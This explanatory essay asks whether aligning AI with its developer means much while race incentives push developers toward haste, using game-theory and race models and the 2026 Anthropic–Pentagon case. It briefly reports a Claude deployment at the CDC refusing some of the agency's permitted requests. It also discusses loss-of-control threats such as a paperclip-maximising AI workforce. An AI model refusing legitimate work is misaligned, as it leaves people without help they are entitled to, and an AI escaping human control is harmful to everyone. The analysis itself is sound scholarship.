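# Is Narrow AI Alignment Meaningful While the Incentives Behind AI Development Are Unsolved?

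## What do "narrow alignment" and "unsolved incentives" mean?

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that pursues something its developers never intended. A second worry is that companies and states gain from building more capable systems before their rivals do, which can reward them for taking risks. Some critics conclude that aligning an AI with its developer achieves little while those incentives remain. Many alignment researchers reply that the technical problem is separate and worth solving whatever happens to the incentives.

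*Narrow alignment* means that an AI system tries to do what a particular developer or user wants, whatever the effect on others. "Narrow" here describes the alignment, whereas "narrow AI" means a system that handles one kind of task, such as fraud detection. The person or body whose wishes the system should follow is its *principal*, a term from economics. The *incentives* are the rewards and penalties that push developers and states toward speed or toward care. They count as unsolved as long as each party does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off.

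### Christiano's definition

The best-known version of narrow alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In 2018 he proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He has since called this property *intent alignment*, including in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast.

The key word in this definition is "trying". Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer and still gets things wrong. The assistant might go out to buy apples, thinking the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. An AI that did the same would be aligned on this definition, because it was trying to get what the employer wanted. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned AI could even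 try to build an aligned successor and build an unaligned one by mistake.

The opposite case is a highly competent system that pursues a different goal from ours. Christiano gave Filan the standard example of an AI whose goal is a long-run future with a lot of paperclips, while humanity's is to flourish. If such systems are far more competent than people, the compromise between the two goals will probably favour paperclips. He was picturing a workforce more than a single rogue machine, as if "for every flesh and blood human there were 10 bad employees". People would struggle to take the work back because nobody else could do it as efficiently.

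Christiano deliberately excluded problems such as working out what people really want and settling questions of moral philosophy. He first argued that these problems seemed much less urgent and would probably need quite different methods. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, objected that the definition made problems seem less important when they might be just as pressing, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano answered that he should not have put it that way, because a definition is a bad tool for ranking research, and that he did not find it obvious that alignment should take priority. He still kept the problems separate so that people could compare them and work on each in its own terms.

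Governance also falls outside the definition. Christiano's (2019) talk *AI alignment landscape* treats alignment as one part of making AI go well, alongside the competence of the systems and society's ability to cope with their effects. It includes policy work both to help developers bear the *alignment tax* (the speed, money or performance they give up by using an aligned system) and to help society handle AI's impacts. The researcher Rohin Shah, summarising the talk, still gave a reason for treating motivation as the main technical problem: a well-meaning system will hopefully check with people before it does anything unusual and irreversible, so its other failings matter less.

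Christiano presents intent alignment as only part of a good outcome. He told Filan that alignment failures reduce humanity's expected potential by perhaps 10% or 20%, and he named other risks. The one that scared him most was that AI would change how people think about what they value and they would end up content with a bad answer.

He also conceded that the definition is imprecise, and the imprecision matters. The apples and oranges example is easy to classify only because the mistake is small. If a system watches a person's behaviour and infers an entirely wrong goal, one observer could say it is trying to help but is mistaken about what the person wants, while another could say it is pursuing something else.

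### Broader and narrower senses

An older definition of alignment is much broader. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry on the reference website Arbital, defined the field as the study of how to develop advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned that safety is part of the engineering, since nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. On this reading, if developers rush out obedient systems and disaster follows, alignment has failed, because running those systems did not produce good outcomes. On Christiano's reading, the same systems could be perfectly aligned, and the failure would lie elsewhere. Some of the disagreement over whether alignment is "meaningful" comes from people using both senses at once.

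Dai holds that the broad sense came first and should keep the name. Christiano objects that the broad sense excludes almost nothing, since nearly everyone who works on AI, including those who only make it more capable, believes their work improves outcomes. Early usage does not settle the dispute. Two years before Christiano's narrow formulation, Yudkowsky himself co-wrote one in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), which asked how to keep a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators".

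The word "alignment" also leaves open what a system should align with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, lists six candidates. The first is instructions, and following them to the letter is narrower still than intent alignment. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Both outcomes match the instruction but miss the intention behind it. That intention is Gabriel's second candidate and roughly what Christiano thinks a system should align with.

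Gabriel considered four more candidates, because an intention can be irrational, misinformed or cruel. The third is the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, but addicts prefer things that harm them, and people who have had little often learn to want little. The fourth is the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, though such a person might still want to hurt somebody. The fifth is the person's objective interests, which rule out self-harm but may include stealing. The last is values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it, and the difficulty is deciding who chooses them. Gabriel thought that principles could combine several of these, for example by letting people direct an AI freely unless it would harm others.

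Most of the list concerns one person and one machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which Gabriel co-wrote, observed that alignment research had tended to have the same focus, and suggested that alignment with instructions and intentions might be a step toward a more social kind of alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) returned to Gabriel's list and asked the still-open question of whether developers should consider only the user or find ways to count other people too.

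The economics paper *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, where a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on third parties, from *social alignment*, where it serves everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds but also sharply increases political polarisation, and Mark carries on as before when he finds out. Making the model more obedient would not help, because it already does what Mark wants. Korinek and Balwit therefore treat direct alignment mainly as an engineering problem and social alignment as a problem for governance, which has to change Mark's incentives.

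### Why haste can pay

Mark's company benefits from the engagement, while other people live with the polarisation. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality* because it falls on people other than the one who chooses to create it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the drivers who buy the cars, and a carmaker that answers only to its customers will spend too little on protecting pedestrians. Much of the possible harm from AI would also fall on people who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that let people make sexual images of others without their consent, and adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed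 or hard to trace. In a very large disaster, the damage could also exceed what a company is able to pay. Damage beyond that limit costs it nothing extra, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

Developers also have an incentive to be first. An early developer can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and take scarce chips, data and researchers before others reach them. When developers or states gain from reaching a capability before their rivals, they are in an *AI race*. Testing and delay put the gains from being first at risk, and Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that, across models of these races, the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. The size of that value is uncertain. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, pointed out that latecomers can copy the leader's research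 and learn from its mistakes, and that in many industries this has outweighed the head start. They presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

Safety also has features of a *public good*, something that benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), the benefits of preparing for AI failures spread across many parties, while the costs fall on those who slow down or keep emergency capacity in reserve. Developers share some of those benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident is remembered for doing to nuclear power, but that each firm is still tempted to leave the expense of care to the others. States face a similar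 temptation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how they gain when other countries restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own.

Some incentives discourage haste. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts award damages, and many people who run AI companies care about what their systems do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI system to competing firms. Unsafe behaviour costs those firms money, so they pay more for a safer system, and stronger competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. However, this competition is among customers, and the model's main version leaves out rival providers, who would be the ones racing.

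### A coordination problem in numbers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between care and haste. Care includes paying for alignment work and testing, and accepting delay. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by hurrying. A therefore does better by hurrying in either case. The same is true of B, so both hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a *coordination problem*, in which each party's best individual choice leaves them all worse off than an agreement would.

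Trust alone does not make care the better choice. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. A's expected payoff is then 3*p* from care and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from haste. Haste is better by 1 however much A trusts B, so the payoffs themselves have to change. If customers punished a lone hasty developer enough to cut its payoff from 4 to 2, care would be better whenever A thought B more likely than not to be careful. A *common rule*, one that binds every competitor at once, could make care better whatever A believed about B, for example by imposing a fine of 2 for any haste.

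The table counts only the payoffs to the two developers. A price war between shops has the same structure, but it benefits the public. In an AI race the public bears part of the risk, so mutual haste may be worse than the pair of ones suggests. The table also understates the chances of cooperation. Real developers interact repeatedly, so they can reward care and retaliate against haste, and they can choose how much care to take. Askell and colleagues called it an open question whether AI development would become a problem of this kind.

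They also gave drug companies as an example of solved incentives. These companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought this was most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make a drug company bear more of the cost of its own failures. Opinion divides on whether anyone can do the same for AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found that papers on the subject largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforce it.

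### Five forms of the charge

The complaint that narrow alignment achieves little under these conditions comes in five forms, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. Narrow alignment is incomplete as an idea, because nobody can call a system aligned or safe without saying who controls it and what they want from it.
2. It goes underfunded in a race, since a developer that pays for it in full may lose ground to one that does not.
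3. Alignment research is counterproductive, because systems that do what people ask are more useful and sell better, which draws in more money and speeds up the race.
4. The market bends it, so that developers train their models toward whatever brings in users and revenue, even where this departs from what the users would want on reflection.
5. Even complete success would be insufficient, because AI systems that each served their own principal faithfully could still carry on their principals' conflicts to everyone's cost.

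## Can an AI be called aligned or safe without saying who controls it?

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no purely technical field of AI research, including technical alignment and technical AI safety, is helpful in itself. He was writing for colleagues who want to do good and hope to find a research area so clearly beneficial that they can stop worrying about corporate ethics and geopolitics.

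### Critch's argument

Critch argues that an alignment technique that makes an AI do what someone wants will work for anyone who has it, including people who want something harmful or reckless. Whether the technique makes humanity safer therefore depends on who receives it, what they do with it and what constrains them. A researcher who understands only the technique cannot predict this, so Critch concludes that researchers need a social model, meaning a picture of how people, companies and governments will apply their work.

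He gave three examples. A user can ask an obedient AI to help write the code for a more powerful and unsafe one, which he noted had gone from science fiction to standard practice. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful AI will give true answers to somebody who is making something dangerous. (Critch also holds that alignment work almost always brings products to market sooner, which is a separate charge.)

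Obedience is his best example, because the assistant does exactly what intent alignment requires and all the danger comes from the request. Interpretability is a less clear example, since a tool that speeds up a developer's work may also show that a model is unsafe to release.

Readers of the post looked for exceptions. One suggested that some technical work is very positive, such as alarming demonstrations and tests for dangerous capabilities. But such work helps by changing what people believe and do, so anyone who recommends it is relying on a social model. Another reader described an AI that would research human values and then pursue what it found. If those values are facts about how humans evolved, the result might hardly depend on who started the process. The same reader called these assumptions strong and agreed that, in general, a technique could have very different results in North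 Korea and North America.

A third reader proposed aligning AI with human flourishing instead of with the user. Critch shared the goal but said nobody could check whether the research served it without knowing how people would use the results.

The most dismissive reader compared the post to announcing that ball bearings are not perfect spheres, arguing that every general claim is an approximation and should be judged by whether it is a good one. This objection is fair, because Critch shows that alignment research *can* do harm, but a researcher choosing what to work on also needs to know how likely the harm is and how it compares with the benefit.

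### The reply: aligned, and harmful anyway

One critic, replying to Critch, agreed that an AI that does what its user wants could destroy the world, but would describe that outcome as "we successfully aligned AI and things went wrong anyway". On this view, the concept of alignment is coherent even when an aligned AI serves a harmful user. In response to Critch's practical advice, the critic argued that anyone who thinks AI escaping control is a much larger danger than AI obeying the wrong people should expect obedience research to help on balance, even if it brings powerful AI sooner.

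The conceptual part of the reply holds under Christiano's definition of alignment but not under Yudkowsky's broader one. Critch can accept either definition, because his claim is about whether humanity ends up safer.

The practical half depends on quantities that nobody has measured, but a little algebra shows which ones matter. Let *P* be the probability that AI escapes human control with disastrous results. Let *m* be the probability that, if AI stays under control, the people in charge of it cause an equally bad disaster. The total risk is then

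*P* + (1 − *P*)*m*.

If obedience research lowers *P* by *d* and doesn't change *m*, the total risk falls by *d*(1 − *m*), which is an improvement unless disaster under human control is certain. Distrust of the people in charge is therefore a reason to expect less benefit from the research, but it isn't enough to show that the research is harmful.

Critch's worry needs the research to raise *m* as well, for instance by making harmful plans easier to carry out or by putting them within reach of more people. If *m* rises by *e*, the research helps only when

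*d*(1 − *m*) > *e*(1 − *P* + *d*).

Suppose that *P* falls from 20% to 10% and that *m* starts at 10%. The total risk begins at 28%, and *m* would have to double to 20% to cancel the gain. If *P* instead falls from 4% to 2%, *m* only has to rise from 10% to just under 12% to cancel it. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone can work on obedience without settling who will use the AI only if they think loss of control is a large danger.

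The calculation also treats the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is worse than losing control to a machine would give *m* more weight, and someone who expects society to recover from human misrule would give it less.

### Whose wishes?

Critch describes an AI that does what "someone" wants. Many definitions of alignment leave that person unidentified. Korinek and Balwit, who distinguished direct from social alignment, reviewed several of these definitions. Christiano's definition names the operator, so they class it as direct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote of machines whose objectives are imperfectly aligned with "our own", and the writer Brian Christian wanted models to do "what we want". In both cases, "we" could mean all of humanity or a much smaller group.

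Examining a model alone cannot always show which kind of alignment failure has occurred, because that can depend on what the person controlling it wants. Korinek and Balwit give two versions of their social network example. In the first, Mark carries on despite the polarisation, and they count this as a failure of social alignment. In the second, the polarisation dismays him, and they count the same model as a failure of direct alignment because he had given it too narrow a version of what he wanted.

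The charge of incompleteness is partly correct. A listener learns little from "this AI is aligned" without knowing what it is aligned with, just as "this town is nearby" is of little use without knowing what the town is near. But "aligned with its operator" specifies this, and a researcher can study that relation without having a view on who the operator should be.

Putting "society" in the operator's place brings difficulties of its own. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal in which society ranks every option and runs the AI itself. The trouble is that a group may have no consistent ranking. Suppose three voters rank options A, B and C as follows:

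| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option an AI chose for the group, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that any method of combining individual rankings that meets a few modest conditions either runs into such problems in some cases or lets one person decide everything.

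People who cannot agree on a full ranking still agree on many comparisons, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. Korinek and Balwit therefore formally define an AI as socially aligned if its choices fit the comparisons on which society generally agrees. Where society has no agreed view, the definition does not constrain the AI's choices. It also does not require an AI to avoid every externality, since a system that displaces some jobs may create enough value to justify using it.

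Agreement also tends to shrink as the group grows. A company's staff and shareholders may want the same thing from its AI, but the people of a country agree on less, and humanity as a whole agrees on less still. Korinek and Balwit suggest that people worldwide might agree on goals such as avoiding human extinction and keeping people involved in the most important decisions of autonomous weapons.

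Narrow alignment is still necessary in Korinek and Balwit's account. Society has mostly governed machines by governing the people who run them. That works only if the operators obey the rules and the machines do what the operators want, and narrow alignment meets the second condition. They want some rules to apply to AI systems directly as well, because operators break rules and machines malfunction. Such rules may even be easier to enforce, since checking a lending algorithm for bias is simpler than checking the separate decisions of many loan officers.

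### Users or developers

For simplicity, Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they note that these could be different parties. They usually are for a commercial chatbot, since one company trains it and millions of other people give it tasks. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger asks what would happen if alignment succeeded for each group.

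Under *user alignment*, each person has a powerful AI that serves them. Krueger compares this to everyone waking up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Present laws and customs depend partly on people not being clever enough to find and exploit every flaw in them. Without that limit, many people would probably start exploiting those flaws at once, and the result might look "a little bit like anarchy". Even users who meant no harm might do damage together, though that is a problem with how their AIs interact.

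In another version of the thought experiment, only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wakes up a million times smarter. This is *developer alignment*, which Krueger expects to bring an extreme concentration of power.

Both stories are persuasive largely because the change happens overnight. Krueger concedes that society might adapt its norms to user alignment if the change came smoothly enough. Real products also mix the two arrangements, because the developer sets limits and the user gives instructions within them. Loosening those limits shifts power from the developer to users, including malicious ones.

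Some people would accept concentrated control of AI as the lesser danger. They reason that if the company or country that wins the AI race means well, sharing its systems with everybody would only arm those who don't, and if it means badly, nobody will be able to make it share. But this argument applies only after somebody has won, and until then other people can still influence who leads and what rules bind them. Good intentions are also a weak guarantee, because, as Korinek and Balwit observe, an altruist who misreads what society wants, or fails to notice when that changes, becomes a dictator unless some democratic process can correct the mistake.

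### The sociotechnical critics

A broader group of critics thinks the search for a technical solution starts in the wrong place. They call AI *sociotechnical*, meaning that its effects come from both the software and the people and institutions around it. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They noted that companies were apparently investing heavily in that agenda while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They wrote that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI.

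That claim combines two others, that technical work will not be sufficient and that a sociotechnical approach would be. Alignment researchers such as Christiano accept the first. Whether the second is true depends on how much engineering the approach includes. If it includes making systems that reliably do what people ask, narrow alignment is part of it.

The philosophers Friederich and Dung object to the way people talk about alignment. The title of *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) refers to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, which had a technical goal and a clear finish. They find five assumptions in much of the talk about "solving" alignment:

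- A system is either aligned or it isn't.
- Alignment is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world as gold does, rather than a convenient label.
- The problem is mainly scientific and technical.
- People can realistically solve it.
- Researchers can turn it into something clearly testable.

Friederich and Dung argue that each assumption may be false and that together they may push society to build and deploy AI faster than is responsible. For example, if alignment is seen as a task that can be finished, a company can announce that it has finished it. Krueger argues that treating alignment as all or nothing is also dangerous because a partly aligned system can be useful enough to sell before anyone has good reason to trust it.

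Their objection counts against slogans more than against Christiano's definition. He admits his concept is imprecise, and a researcher can try to improve a system's motives without believing the problem will one day be over. Whether the slogans have made anyone hurry is a factual question that conceptual analysis can't answer.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) offers a more detailed alternative, based on the economist's model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix separates three sources of trouble. The system's formal objective may differ from what the principal wants, the principal may know too little to check what the system is doing, and the system may serve some people at the expense of others.

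Predictive policing is an example of all three. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from past arrests, which are a better record of where police have been than of where crime has occurred. Heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests, so the software sends more police there, who make still more arrests. Residents bear the consequences and have the least opportunity to inspect or correct the model.

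By contrast, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has a narrow task, and relatively few people have competing interests in how it does that task. LaCroix infers that alignment gets harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. He considers complete alignment with everyone an incoherent idea for sufficiently complex systems. The useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

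LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance rather than of engineering alone, but the framework supports a more modest claim. It treats the three sources of trouble as separable, so fixing any one need not fix the others. A perfectly fair institution could choose an objective and still get a system that pursues a poor substitute for it, as LaCroix argues against people who hope a fair decision procedure would be enough.

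LaCroix also assumes that AI systems have no values of their own, only objectives that people program into them. Researchers who fear loss of control dispute this, because training may produce goals that nobody chose. If they are right, the engineering problem is larger than the framework allows.

A survey of the field gives the critics some evidence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected 576 papers that cited four influential papers on training models to follow human preferences, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and reviewed the remaining 94. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person likes better.

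The sample comes from one research tradition and stops in 2024, so its findings can't be generalized to the whole field. They also count more against some projects than others. A researcher who wants an AI to follow its operator doesn't need a theory of human values, since the operator supplies the goal, but a developer who advertises a "value-aligned" product does. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives based on such a claim, which nobody had independently evaluated.

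### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who decides what an AI may do reached the American courts. It was between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

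That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The restrictions were in the contract, separate from the training that made Claude follow people's intentions. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using the model. If an officer had asked for something the contract prohibited and Claude had tried to do it, Claude would have been aligned with its operator in Christiano's sense while helping that operator break an agreement with its developer. Limits can also be built into the product. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix.

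Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two kinds of reasons. The first was reliability: Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, and in mass surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. These would be failures of direct alignment, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to care about them. The second was that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. This concerns social alignment, and Korinek and Balwit had used the same example in 2022. Surveillance used to require so much labour that its cost limited it, so there was less need for legal limits.

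The government's case rested on accountability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business. It objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. But requiring operations to be lawful offers little protection where the law has fallen behind the technology, and the Americans whom such surveillance would affect had no part in the negotiation.

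Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This matters for Critch's advice to consider who will receive a technique, because a developer can choose its customers only as far as the state allows.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results.

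On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The judge wrote that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere but could not punish the company in this way. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic had also shown, without contradiction, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

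On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a broader 2018 procurement law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military would need new versions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

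The majority treats alignment training as a kind of control the developer keeps after the sale. Every buyer of a model trained by someone else is in this position, so the government had to explain why Anthropic in particular was a danger. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that, at the hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A technical test of whether Claude follows instructions could not settle that worry, because it concerned what Anthropic might later decide to permit.

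On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had not yet decided, and the designation remained in force.

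## Why would competing developers spend too little on safety?

Even if researchers published a reliable way to make powerful AI systems do what their developers want, developers would still have to spend time and computing power on using it. A developer in a race might skip it for fear of falling behind. On this version of the charge, alignment research could therefore succeed without protecting anyone.

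Economists and AI researchers have modelled how developers decide how much to spend on safety. Their models differ on when a race becomes dangerous, largely because they are based on different assumptions about what developers know about each other and whether developers can respond.

### A race the least careful team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. A team can therefore win by being more capable or less careful.

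After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Any team could choose complete safety, so the only thing in doubt is whether developers would use methods they already have. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose *n* teams have all chosen the same safety level, and one of them considers cutting its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely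 by ε. The team gains by cutting until

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and it stays completely safe if this formula gives 1 or more.

With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each could expect to do twice as well if both were completely safe, but then either could gain by reducing its own safety slightly. The choice of one half by both is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

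Ignorance turns out to be the safest condition. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but if its lead is narrow, it has to cut safety to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. At *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

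Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Reducing enmity always lowers the danger. In the two-team race, halving *e* lowers the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%.

A higher *μ* also lowers the risk, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. Alignment methods that took less away from a careful team's score would have the same effect. The model therefore supports the critics' fear that developers would leave good methods unused, but it also implies that alignment researchers can help by reducing the alignment tax.

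The teams in this model choose once, and they cannot watch each other or make agreements. The contest also ends with the first AI, so a team that comes second with a better product gets no reward.

### Racing against safety research

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models developers as choosing how fast to go instead of how much precaution to take. Three companies go through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power, or *compute*, among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. At racing speed, half the compute goes to capability research and 5% to safety research, and the takeoff takes 18 months.

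The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, would occur if it had not occurred already:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × exp(−*S*).

*F* is how capable the AI is. *h*(*F*) is the hazard of having such a system in use, and *k*(*F*) is the hazard of each step toward a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. A year of safety research at the racing rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. *H* is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). For the racing companies, *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

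In this model, companies that slow down spend longer with each dangerous system, but they know more about safety by the time they reach the most dangerous ones. A limit on speed is worth having only because safety researchers learn something in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure. With Gan's numbers, a racing company would then not slow down at all, and a common rule would not require it to.

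The more companies lose by waiting a month, the less delay they will accept. Acting together under a common rule, they would accept another month if it lowered *H* by at least 0.0025, the assumed loss from receiving their profits a month later. A racing company would want a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Part of the difference is an externality, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.0075.

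The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Half of the industry's final value goes to the leader as a prize, and a year's head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning it from 33% to 55%. The industry gains nothing from this contest, because one of the companies wins the prize however fast they all move.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
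|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but with no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule comes close to stopping capability research, but the takeoff still finishes in under six years because the companies' compute keeps doubling every six months. Politicians might find it easier to accept a rule with a delay of no more than a year, but that rule leaves the chance of a catastrophe at nearly 50%.

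If only one company cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals reduce theirs just from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop in risk is about a quarter of what binding all three companies would achieve.

Spending more on safety without limiting speed also has a modest effect. Gan considers a rule that makes every company put 25% of its compute into safety research, five times the original share. Because of diminishing returns, the companies gain safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. They also respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all the remaining 75% of their compute into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, whereas adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. Companies would also speed up if safety research became more productive. If each month of research yielded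 25% more knowledge, the probability would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% after the companies sped up.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore assumes a race and shows how much the companies must value the prize to race despite such danger.

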